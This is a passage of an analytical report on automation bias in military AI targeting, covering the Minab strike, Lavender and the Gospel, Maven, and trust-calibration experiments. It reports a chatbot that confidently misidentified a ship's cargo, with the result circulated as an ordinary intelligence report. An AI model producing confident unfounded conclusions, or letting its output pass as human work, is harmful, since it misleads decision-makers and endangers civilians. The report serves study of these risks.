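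The Pentagon had released no findings more than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). CNN reported in July that military leaders had held off ordering a standard review of the intelligence behind the strike. The Defense Intelligence Agency had been asked to join only an earlier, more superficial review, according to Egypt Independent. Without the standard review, the investigation could have established who approved the target but missed why the record was wrong.

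The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran published its conclusions on 17 September. Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was responsible for strikes on the school and a sports facility, and that these were war crimes. EconoTimes quotes the crime at the school as "making a civilian object the object of an attack". "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

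As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not published its findings. Representative Jason Crow had asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to give a release date by 26 October. Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections.

Central Command did not wait for publication before changing its procedures. Together with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office, it made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises another Bloomberg report from September:

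- Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target and flag anomalies and inconsistencies.
- It can help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use.
- Analysts receive more information from public sources about civilian activity near a target.
- Staff follow stricter procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before commanders authorise strikes.

These changes address several of the reported failures. A comparison with public sources, for example, could have revealed the school's website. But Maven still cannot correct the military's official databases, so an error it flags can remain there until somebody fixes the record. Some staff reportedly believed before Minab that the software would catch old data, and the new alerts could strengthen that belief. Central Command has published no figures on how many outdated targets the new version finds or misses.

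### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

During the war with Iran, US forces also prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. CNN revealed the incident on 18 September 2026, and *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarizes it in detail.

An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

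The report's familiar format apparently made its conclusion look like ordinary intelligence work. Officers who read it may not have known that they were relying on a chatbot. Even those who were properly sceptical of AI could have believed the report, because they trusted the organisation that produced it. Keating's description of the incident as a textbook example of automation bias fits the analyst better than the people who read the report.

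Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence. They found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo and called off the operation. CNN did not report why they looked again or which detail exposed the error, so it is unclear whether they were doing a routine check or someone happened to be suspicious.

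The account rests on four anonymous sources. One said the report "almost started a war", but that is the source's opinion, and a boarding might have caused only a diplomatic dispute. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying. Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN found that the US military had no single standard for verifying information that AI produces.

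Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now studies wargames at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers were failing to explain the uncertainty in their data long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident while knowing less about where the data came from.

### Comparing the cases

The next table compares where the errors began and how much time people had to find them.

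| Case | Where the error began | Evidence that could expose it | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet warning, 1983 | Satellites misread sunlight | Ground radar and the small number of missiles | Minutes |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Crew misread or misreported accurate data | The ship's own altitude readings | About seven minutes |
| Tornado, 2003 | Software misclassified an aircraft | Other units' radar and identification signals | About one minute |
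| Minab, 2026 | Staff left an old record uncorrected | Recent images, public websites and the 2019 note | Years to correct the record |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Chatbot misidentified the cargo | The original intelligence | Not reported |

No general instruction to trust machines more, or less, would have helped in every case. The crew of the *Vincennes* needed to rely more on the numbers Aegis displayed, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado needed to doubt their system's classification. A commander who learned from only one of these incidents might have fired on the Tornado or ignored a real missile.

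More time did not guarantee a better check. The Patriot crew had a minute and believed they might die if they waited. The Minab site was a fixed building that had been on file for years, and leaving it off the first day's target list would have harmed the US campaign very little. If the standard of evidence depends on weighing the harm of a wrongful strike against that of a missed target, the planners should have demanded much stronger evidence than the Patriot crew.

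A person could have stopped the attack in nearly every case. The F/A-18 shootdown is a partial exception, because the officer who readied the launchers may not have realised that the system would then fire. Petrov and the officials who examined the ship report did better than the others because they checked the machine's conclusion against other evidence or the material it was based on. At Minab, senior commanders reportedly bypassed warnings that should have prompted the same kind of check.

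### Why famous incidents cannot give an error rate

Calculating an error rate requires a count of every case where the system could have erred, and lists of incidents leave out most of them. For Patriot, the rate also depends on which cases are counted. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. But if Patriot batteries fired at nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, 18% of those engagements were mistakes. The first figure describes the risk to a pilot on one flight, and the second is closer to what a crew needs to know when the system recommends firing.

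In an opinion piece for Foreign Policy in Focus, Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. Dividing one known disaster by 13,500 gives an error rate below 0.01%, but this assumes that the database correctly identified every other target. Nobody has published a check of the others. A missile that destroyed an empty warehouse instead of a weapons store would probably never make the news.

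Incidents also become famous because of their consequences. The school in Minab drew investigators and reporters from around the world because more than 100 children died there. If the same outdated record had led to a strike on an abandoned building, the software and the staff would have made the same mistake, but probably no one outside the military would have heard of it. Near misses are even easier to hide, and the public learned of the Chinese ship only because people talked to CNN.

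Successes also leave few records, whether staff correctly reject a bad recommendation on an ordinary day or, as often happens, follow the machine when it is right. Petrov's story survived because the stakes were extreme, so we cannot infer from it how often officers who overrule a warning are right.

Which of these cases count as machine errors is unclear. Aegis measured the airliner's altitude correctly, and Maven apparently repeated a false record that people had failed to update. An analyst who counted both as machine errors would get a different error rate from one who counted neither. The machines also had little in common, so the performance of a 1983 satellite warning system cannot be used to estimate how often a chatbot misreads a cargo list.

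An armed force could estimate how often a machine's advice is wrong by investigating a random sample of its past recommendations, including those the staff rejected. If it examined 300 and found no errors, it could conclude only that the true error rate was probably below 1%. At a rate of 1%, a list of 1,000 targets could still contain about ten mistakes.

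## How pace, orders and accountability shape reliance

An army can decide in advance, through its orders, how far it will rely on a machine's recommendations. Those orders can set the score at which software flags a person, the number of sources an analyst must consult, the rank of the officer who approves a strike and the number of civilian deaths that officer may accept. An analyst who passes a recommendation after a glance may be following procedure rather than placing special trust in the machine.

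### How much time each target gets

The average review time per target is:

reviewers × working minutes per reviewer / number of targets

Suppose ten analysts each spend eight hours a day reviewing targets, a total of 4,800 minutes. The machine is wrong one time in ten, and a full check takes 30 minutes and catches three-quarters of the errors. These figures and the other catch rates in the table are invented.

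| Targets per day | Minutes per target | Wrong recommendations | Share caught | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 120 | 4 | 75% | 1 |
| 160 | 30 | 16 | 75% | 4 |
| 480 | 10 | 48 | 50% | 24 |
| 1,600 | 3 | 160 | 10% | 144 |

From the second row to the last, targets increase tenfold and wrong approvals increase 36-fold, although the machine is equally reliable in both.

The army could keep the 30-minute check and let a backlog build. If 200 targets arrive each day and the analysts finish 160, 480 targets will be waiting after 12 days, which is three days' work. The evidence for each target will be three days older by the time someone reviews it. That may not matter for a bunker, but a vehicle will probably have moved.

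A better compromise is to spend more time on the targets where a mistake is most likely or would do the most harm. If 100 of 480 targets are near homes and get the full check, the analysts still have almost five minutes for each of the others. Someone has to decide which targets get the full check, and an out-of-date record could put a target in the wrong group.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's use of two decision-support systems in Gaza is the best-documented example of orders that set reliance in advance. The Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender scores people. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the Gospel produced 100 a day, according to a December 2024 Washington Post investigation. At that pace, the military would need about 730 times as many reviewers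 to give each target as much time as before.

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) gave the first detailed account of Lavender. The investigation, for +972 Magazine and Local Call, was based on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Lavender learned from data about known militants, and features such as sharing a WhatsApp group with one could raise a person's rating. Officers chose the rating at which a person became a potential target. At its peak, Lavender had marked about 37,000 people.

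About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved sweeping use of the lists. From then on, the officers said, they were not required to examine the raw intelligence behind a name. One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man.

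The staff rightly drew the sample from people Lavender had already flagged, so it estimated the share of recommendations that were correct. If the sample had 300 names, the true figure was probably between 87% and 93%. But affiliation with Hamas is a loose standard. One source said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. The check also could not show whether a man would still have the same phone a month later.

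The 90% accuracy figure applied only to the threshold that the staff had tested. B. said that on days when they didn't have enough targets and superiors pressed them to find more, they attacked at a lower threshold. Suppose a list has 10,000 names and 90% are correct. If a lower threshold adds 5,000 names of which 60% are correct, accuracy for the whole list falls to 80%, and an officer who remembered only the original test would not know it had fallen.

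Checking that a target was male caught only one kind of mistake, the flagging of a woman. If 100 of 1,000 flagged people were wrongly flagged and 20 of those were women, the check would remove the 20 women and leave 80 errors among 980 names. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man, and hearing a male voice would not expose those mistakes.

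A shortage of staff does not fully explain the 20 seconds. The Post reported that the target centre had about 300 soldiers working around the clock. If each had reviewed names for eight hours a day, they could have spent an hour on each of the 37,000 in just over 15 days. Many had other work, so it would have taken longer. One of Abraham's sources said that junior militants were not worth the manpower. B. also said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His concern about grieving soldiers is a fair reason to let a machine rank the names, but it does not justify no longer checking them.

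Other orders set how many civilians a strike could kill. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, a New York Times investigation (Kingsley, 2024), reports that an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 let officers endanger up to 20 people in each airstrike. The army approved Lavender's lists about two weeks later, so the software did not cause the change.

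These limits may have mattered more than Lavender's errors. If 100 strikes each killed five bystanders, and ten of the strikes targeted the wrong man, they would kill 510 people who were not militants. A perfect Lavender would prevent the ten mistaken strikes and save 60 of those people, but the other 450 would still die.

The Post describes another fixed threshold, in a program that one unit used to assess about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The program estimated occupancy by dividing the number of people in a district, counted from mobile phones, by the number thought to live there. If the result was 25% or less, the building showed green and could go to a commander for a decision. A block that normally housed 40 people could show green with ten still inside. The count missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had run out.

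### What the Israeli military denies

Israel's military, the IDF, told The Guardian that it did not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone was a terrorist. It called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said the result was not a list of people approved for attack. Its directives required analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures required a separate assessment of expected civilian harm for each.

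The IDF's denial that it used any prediction is hard to accept. In a 2023 lecture that Abraham quotes, the head of an Israeli military data-science centre described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said his team ranked the results and set the threshold. Three people familiar with Lavender also told the Post about its scores. The directives may well have said what the IDF says they did, but the dispute is over whether officers had to follow them in the first weeks of the war.

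The Post later found that vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours, which complicates the 20-second figure. Before the war, the military required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but it cut this to one when the war began. Kahn and colleagues cite the Post in judging that the early reports of decisions within seconds were "likely incorrect". They think Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted.

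Both investigations support their second point well. Their first goes too far, because the Post also reported that some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without corroborating Lavender's output at all, and that at times the only check was whether the target was male. Both accounts could be true of different units or different times. Nobody outside the military knows how many targets got 20 seconds and how many got five hours. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot fully test the reported claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them.

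A former senior official told the Post that senior commanders' intelligence reports did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person, and another doubted that the people preparing the reports always knew. An internal audit had found one language-processing program less accurate than a human officer. Even a commander who knew about the audit could not have given that program's findings less weight, because the reports did not identify them.

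### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

Project Maven's software reached US forces in Somalia in December 2017, years before the current Maven Smart System. In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published a joint investigation of what followed, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026). It compares Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in the two years before Maven's arrival with those in the two years after. The first three rows come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last row is derived from them.

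| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If the average number of civilians killed per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 reflect a higher average toll per strike.

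The Intercept acknowledges that the comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes in the campaign. In 2017 President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of contractors.

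The timing also weakens the case against Maven. Space Daily's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate* (2019) reports that Amnesty International found strikes surged in April 2017, eight months before the software arrived. Amnesty counted 34 strikes in the rest of that year, more than in the previous five years combined. The "before" period therefore includes the start of the escalation.

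The death counts are also disputed. By early 2020, US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia, according to The Intercept (2020). Yet the command's internal documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alone alleging that attacks had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. Airwars' minimum is probably closer to the truth than Africa Command's figure, but Airwars could also have recorded more deaths after 2017 because of increased attention from journalists.

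A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. But *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the number of strikes Maven supported remains classified. The US military may not even be able to identify those strikes, since a spokesperson said in March 2026 that it had "no way of knowing" whether specific airstrikes had used AI (Airwars, *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?*, 2026).

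During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men. A passenger, Barakat, survived but lost an arm. He said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection did not establish that the people in it were a threat.

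### Whether faster analysis can spare civilians

Military officials and suppliers argue that better analysis protects civilians. The IDF told the Post that its tools had "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process". Palantir said Maven was critical to protecting civilians in war. Blaise Misztal, a policy analyst whom the IDF had briefed on its systems, argued that finding enemy weapons faster would shorten a war and so reduce casualties.

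It is reasonable to expect some benefit from machine advice. Software can search years of satellite images for a buried rocket launcher in 30 minutes, a job that took analysts a week. It could search just as quickly for signs of a school or a clinic, and Central Command added a similar feature to Maven after the strike in Minab. Fresher information could also keep a force from bombing a house that its target has left.

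Whether civilians benefit from targeting software depends on how staff use the time it saves. Suppose ten analysts work a combined 80 hours a day, and each target takes two hours to find and one to check. They can handle about 27 targets a day. If software makes the search almost instant, they could spend nearly three hours checking each of those 27 targets. They could also keep the one-hour check and approve 80 targets, or cut the check to ten minutes and approve 480. Only the first option reduces the risk to civilians at each target without increasing the number of targets.

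Neither side has published figures that would settle the matter. The Intercept found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but too much else had changed for its Somalia data to reveal a modest benefit. The IDF and Palantir statements don't compare strikes with and without the software. Misztal's argument also assumes that the extra targets help end the war, but the war in Gaza was in its fifteenth month when the Post published his remarks.

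Lawfare blames the Pentagon's process for selecting targets, whether or not AI is part of it. This fits the evidence from Gaza, where the same Lavender list could have led to a five-hour review or a 20-second one. But the software also influences the review, because supplying far more targets makes a short one more tempting.

### Who gets the blame

An officer who disagrees with a machine has to think about the inquiry that may follow. Writing for the Modern War Institute, Hay argues that an officer who follows personal judgement and is wrong may look negligent, while one who follows the machine can claim to have used the most advanced tool available.

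Unequal blame could distort an officer's decision about whether to override a machine. Suppose the officer expects 10 units of blame for overriding a machine that proves right, and 2 for following one that proves wrong. To minimize expected blame, the officer should override the machine only when the chance that it is wrong exceeds 83%. An officer who is 80% sure that the machine is wrong would therefore still follow it. If the two penalties were equal, the threshold would be 50%.

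The penalties can also be reversed. After a scandal over a mistaken strike, an officer might expect a penalty of 10 units for following bad advice and 2 for rejecting good advice. By the same calculation, the officer would then do better to reject any recommendation with more than a 17% chance of being wrong. That threshold may be right for a strike near homes, but it would be dangerous for a missile warning.

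Some mistakes are also easier to discover than others. If an officer removes a man from a target list and the man later attacks a patrol, the log shows who removed him. If the man was a shopkeeper, nothing happens and nobody learns that the officer was right.

Hay's argument is plausible, but it rests on general research about people who rely heavily on AI, not on a study of officers' careers. The evidence for pressure from above is stronger. B. said that superiors shouted at his colleagues to bring more targets. Another of Abraham's sources said he once added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped.

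Officers are less likely to face criminal punishment than a damaged career. In October 2015 a US aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, on the grounds that the crew had not known they were attacking a hospital. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, though some courts also accept recklessness. An officer who honestly believed a wrong recommendation would therefore seldom be convicted, but one who had ignored repeated warnings about the system might be.

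### What law and policy require

No rule of the law of armed conflict mentions AI or automation bias. The main duties are in Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but both accept a duty to take feasible precautions.

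"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A crew with one minute before an apparent missile hits cannot check much. A headquarters that plans to hit fixed buildings next week can check far more, and it should not be able to excuse a 20-second check by citing a pace it chose. An officer who sets the rating at which a person becomes a target is arguably also planning attacks, and so shares the duty to verify targets.

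Defense Department Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, sets US policy on autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", along with realistic testing and training in a system's limits. It does not ban weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, though most need approval from senior officials. Defense One's statement that Pentagon policy requires humans to select every target therefore goes further than the directive. Because the directive covers weapon systems, little of it applies to a program that only recommends targets to a person.

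The directive's definitions were still under debate in July 2026, when Tan (2026) called for an update in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a Pentagon memo set near-term deadlines for creating the command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. A new command does not in itself change the standard for human judgement.

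The United States organised the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The declaration, which is not legally binding, covers military AI in general, including decision support. It calls on states to train the people who use or approve such systems to understand the systems' limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. Israel, Russia and China had not signed as of April 2024, according to Fortune (2024).

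A UN group of government experts has been drafting rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Under its May 2025 text, states would "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". In the week of 18 November 2026, the convention's members were deciding whether to begin treaty negotiations. The UN definition covers only a system that both selects and strikes a target, so Maven would fall outside it. A military might be able to avoid the rules by placing a person between the program that selects targets and the one that strikes them, even if that person approves each target in seconds.

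| Rule | Legally binding | Covers software that only recommends | Main requirement for reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Yes | Yes, through its users' duties | Take feasible steps to verify targets |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Internal policy | Only as part of a weapon system | Allow appropriate human judgement |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | No | Yes | Train users to reduce automation bias |
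| UN draft, May 2025 | No | No | Detect, correct or mitigate automation bias |

None of these sets a minimum review time or a maximum error rate. A fixed number of minutes would suit few situations, since a missile warning and a target list need different checks. But without any set limit, an army can meet a requirement for human approval while leaving the approver too little time to find a mistake. Witnesses similarly warned Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

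In British doctrine, the legal adviser considers whether a force could lawfully strike a target, and the policy adviser considers whether it should. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, notes that a lawful strike may still divide a coalition or lose a force the help of local people. He wants allied governments to agree which judgements must remain human before they fully integrate AI systems. If the review of a strike leaves time only for the legal question, they will have made that choice by default.

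Hudson objects that the US military has no clear public requirement to slow down after grave civilian harm. He points to the "error budget" in software engineering, under which a company whose failures exceed an agreed level stops releasing new versions until it understands the problem. An army could set a similar limit on mistaken strikes and reduce its daily number of targets after exceeding it. It would first have to investigate its strikes thoroughly enough to count the mistakes, because otherwise it could stay within the limit simply by not investigating.

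## Methods for bringing trust into line with reliability

A remedy for over-reliance can increase under-reliance, and vice versa. Suppose 90 of 100 recommendations are right, and a warning makes the staff reject half of the wrong ones and a fifth of the right ones. The warning would prevent 5 mistakes but also lead the staff to reject 18 good recommendations. That might be worthwhile before a strike near homes but not for missile alerts. A useful test of a remedy therefore has to count both the wrong recommendations that staff accept and the right ones they reject.

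Asking people how much they trust a system is a poor substitute for measuring how much they use it. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 active-duty military aviators handled several simulated flight tasks at once, with automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. Their answers to trust questionnaires did not predict how much they used the automation, but they accepted more of its prompts when their workload was higher. A study this small could have missed a modest link between trust and use, though it did detect the effect of workload.

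A US Army programme has had trouble measuring trust. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected data from 114 soldiers at a tabletop exercise, in virtual reality, in mock battles and at live-fire events. Their analysis found that the items on their questionnaire did not group together as questions about trust should. They concluded that this version of the questionnaire might not be a clear measure of trust, and they were still analysing recordings of the soldiers' behaviour.

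### Field tests and what users learn from them

A field test should vary the conditions as well as the system. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, 12 soldiers fired live rounds while wearing goggles that let through different amounts of light. Their rifles carried a device for telling friend from foe that was either 100% or 60% reliable. An army could use a similar design to give a squad separate figures for clear and poor visibility.

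CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which their units may use a decision-support system. A unit might then use a classifier freely in the desert but need a second source in snow. In principle, this makes units less likely to trust the system too much or too little, because it encourages reliance where the system is good and discourages it elsewhere. CSET gives no measurements of the effect.

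Users may trust a human and a machine differently even when their test results are equal. In *Confiance et biais d'automatisation*, Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024) put 37 French student pilots and 37 operational pilots through a simulated ground-attack mission. The pilots chose between information from a human and from an AI system, and the researchers set the reliability of each at 20%, 50%, 70% or 90%. When the two were equally reliable, both groups preferred the human, and the experienced pilots did so more strongly.

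Preferring human advice to machine advice does no harm when the two are equally reliable. It would matter if pilots chose a human adviser who was 70% reliable over a machine that was 90% reliable, which would be algorithm aversion. The West Point cadets, by contrast, responded when an adviser was described as "well tested". Neither experiment had a group that received advice with no information about its reliability, so neither can show how much such information helps.

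### Confidence, source and age

A confidence display is meant to help people decide which recommendations to check. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found that when the AI stated low confidence in a breast-cancer diagnosis, participants trusted it less, agreed with it less often and took longer over each diagnosis. High confidence raised trust slightly. These responses reduce over-reliance if the system's errors are mostly among its low-confidence answers. Otherwise, users spend extra time doubting good advice and accept confident mistakes.

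Showing people an AI's confidence affects their decisions less consistently than their trust. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a 2020 study in which confidence figures helped people calibrate their trust but were not enough to improve the decisions they made with the AI. In a question-answering task, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched their answers.

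Some researchers have improved people's decisions by changing the confidence figures an AI displays. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* cites a 2022 study in which people became more accurate when the AI appeared more confident than it should have been. The paper also reports its own experiment, in which people's decisions improved after a well-calibrated model's figures were adjusted using prospect theory, an account of how people misjudge probabilities. Such an adjustment would be risky in a headquarters, because an officer who compares the displayed figure with a 90% threshold for striking needs the real probability, not one chosen for its effect on the average user.

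The US Army has tested uncertainty displays on soldiers. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, recruited 36 active-duty soldiers and analysed data from 29. In virtual reality, a figure in camouflage walked towards each participant, who had to decide whether it was friendly or an enemy. In all three rounds, simulated software drew a box around the figure, and in two it also showed a threat estimate, as either a bar or a row of ten dots. The estimate became more accurate as the figure approached.

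The researchers expected the estimates to reduce errors but found little evidence of this. They did find a change when the figure started far away and wore a pattern that was entirely friendly or entirely enemy.

| What the soldiers saw | Wrong when they answered "enemy" | Wrong when they answered "friendly" |
|---|---|---|
| Box only | 18% | 38% |
| Box and ten dots | 33% | 37% |
| Box and bar | 39% | 39% |

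The soldiers were more careful about calling someone an enemy when they had only the box, but this caution disappeared with either display. Gardony and colleagues interpret the change as greater trust in the software when the target is hard to see. That trust can be reasonable, but a wrong "enemy" answer here could get a friendly soldier shot. The estimates are imprecise, with a plausible range of 20% to 47% for the 33% figure. The range printed for the bar's "enemy" figure of 39% does not include 39%, so one of those numbers is probably a misprint.

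None of these experiments tested whether showing the source and age of data helps. The argument for showing them comes from incidents such as Minab. Central Command changed Maven after that incident to flag inconsistent intelligence, but published no results. A date is at least easier to interpret than a probability. An analyst who sees "last checked 2016" beside a building knows to check it again if there is time.

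### Explanations

Explanations can make people rely more on a system whether it is right or wrong. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*. They asked 57 civilians with some background in AI to check 20 alerts from software that detects attacks on drone networks. The software was right about 14 alerts and wrong about six, and the researchers made sure its stated confidence did not reveal which ones were wrong.

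One group received no explanations. Another had a dashboard showing which data had influenced each alert and what would have changed the result. The third group could ask a chatbot for the same information. Participants answered once before using these tools and again afterwards.

| Average result | No explanation | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 62% | 74% | 71% |
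| Agreement with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Wrong first answers changed after right advice | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Right first answers kept despite wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 11% |

The explanations reduced under-reliance and increased over-reliance. Accuracy still rose, because the software was usually right. But a participant who accepted every alert without reading anything would have scored 70%, almost the same as the chatbot group.

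The averages also suggest when explanations would do more harm than good. Compared with no explanation, the dashboard led users to correct an extra 15% of their wrong first answers and abandon an extra 28% of their right ones. It therefore helps only if the software could correct the user more than about 1.9 times as often as it could mislead them. For the chatbot, the threshold is about 3.5 times. These figures are rough because each participant saw only six wrong alerts. They still show why an explanation that helps with a good system could be dangerous with one that an enemy has learned to fool.

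The chatbot group gave its tool an average usefulness rating of 4.10, compared with 3.90 in the dashboard group. Trust ratings were nearly identical, so a user survey would not have revealed the difference in how often the two groups gave up right answers.

Adding written reasoning to machine advice may make people rely on it too much. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, wrong suggestions led people into wrong decisions in every format tested. Adding written reasoning significantly increased over-reliance, while highlighting the relevant passages had no significant effect. Readers may feel less need to check the evidence after a fluent explanation, whereas highlighting sends them back to it.

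Giving people more detail about a machine's reasoning does not reliably bring their trust into line with its reliability. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) cites a study in which people who saw each step of a language model's work became more critical but also overloaded, and their teams performed no better. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites other research in which explanations improved reliance when they showed where and why the AI might fail. For example, a warning that a classifier was trained on few pictures of a vehicle in snow would be more useful than a list of reasons why the vehicle looks like a tank.

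In *Trust but Verify*, a US Air Force study of language models, Perry (2026) argues that commanders should not demand explanations during fast operations, since officers cannot fully explain their own decisions either. Perry would instead have commanders rely on testing before a mission and on records the model keeps for review afterwards. This makes sense for a missile warning, but less so for a list of fixed targets, where staff have time to ask what evidence supports each one.

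### Recording the staff's answer first

If analysts write down an answer before seeing the machine's, the machine cannot influence that first answer, but they may still abandon a right answer afterwards. Nguyen and colleagues recorded a first answer from every participant, and those with the chatbot still abandoned most of their right answers when the chatbot was wrong.

The West Point experiment also recorded everyone's first answer, so it did not measure the effect of the recording itself. To do that, researchers would need to compare people who answer first with people who see the machine's answer first. Recording a first answer probably reduces over-reliance on the machine, but people may cling to a wrong answer once they have signed it.

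A headquarters can make the record more useful by keeping an analyst's first answer when the analyst changes it, and by requiring a reason for the change. The reason helps distinguish a change based on new evidence, such as a radar track showing the target moving at 80 kilometres an hour, from one made only because the system labelled the target hostile. At two minutes per target, the procedure would take analysts 16 hours for 480 targets.

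### Training that includes failures

People can learn to correct for a machine's bias if they see enough of its mistakes. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) ran an online experiment with 200 members of the public. In each of 50 rounds, participants watched moving dots, saw an AI's answer about which colour was most common and its confidence in that answer, and judged whether the AI was right. They found out immediately whether they had judged correctly. The colours were equally common, so participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

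The AI was right half the time. One version was overconfident, typically showing about 88% confidence when it was right and 50% when it was wrong. Another was underconfident, and a third had its confidence reversed, so a high figure meant the answer was probably wrong.

| The AI's confidence | Right judgements in rounds 1–10 | Right judgements in rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
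| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

With the overconfident AI, participants at first accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the end, they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones. Practice with feedback therefore reduced over-reliance without making people reject everything. It worked less well when the AI's confidence was reversed, and 44% of that group never learned the pattern.

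The experiment made learning unusually easy. Someone who knew the pattern could have judged with 97% accuracy whether the AI was right from its confidence alone, which few real systems would allow. Participants also saw about 25 mistakes in nine minutes. A soldier using a 95% reliable system would need about 500 cases to encounter as many, and might never find out which cases the system got wrong.

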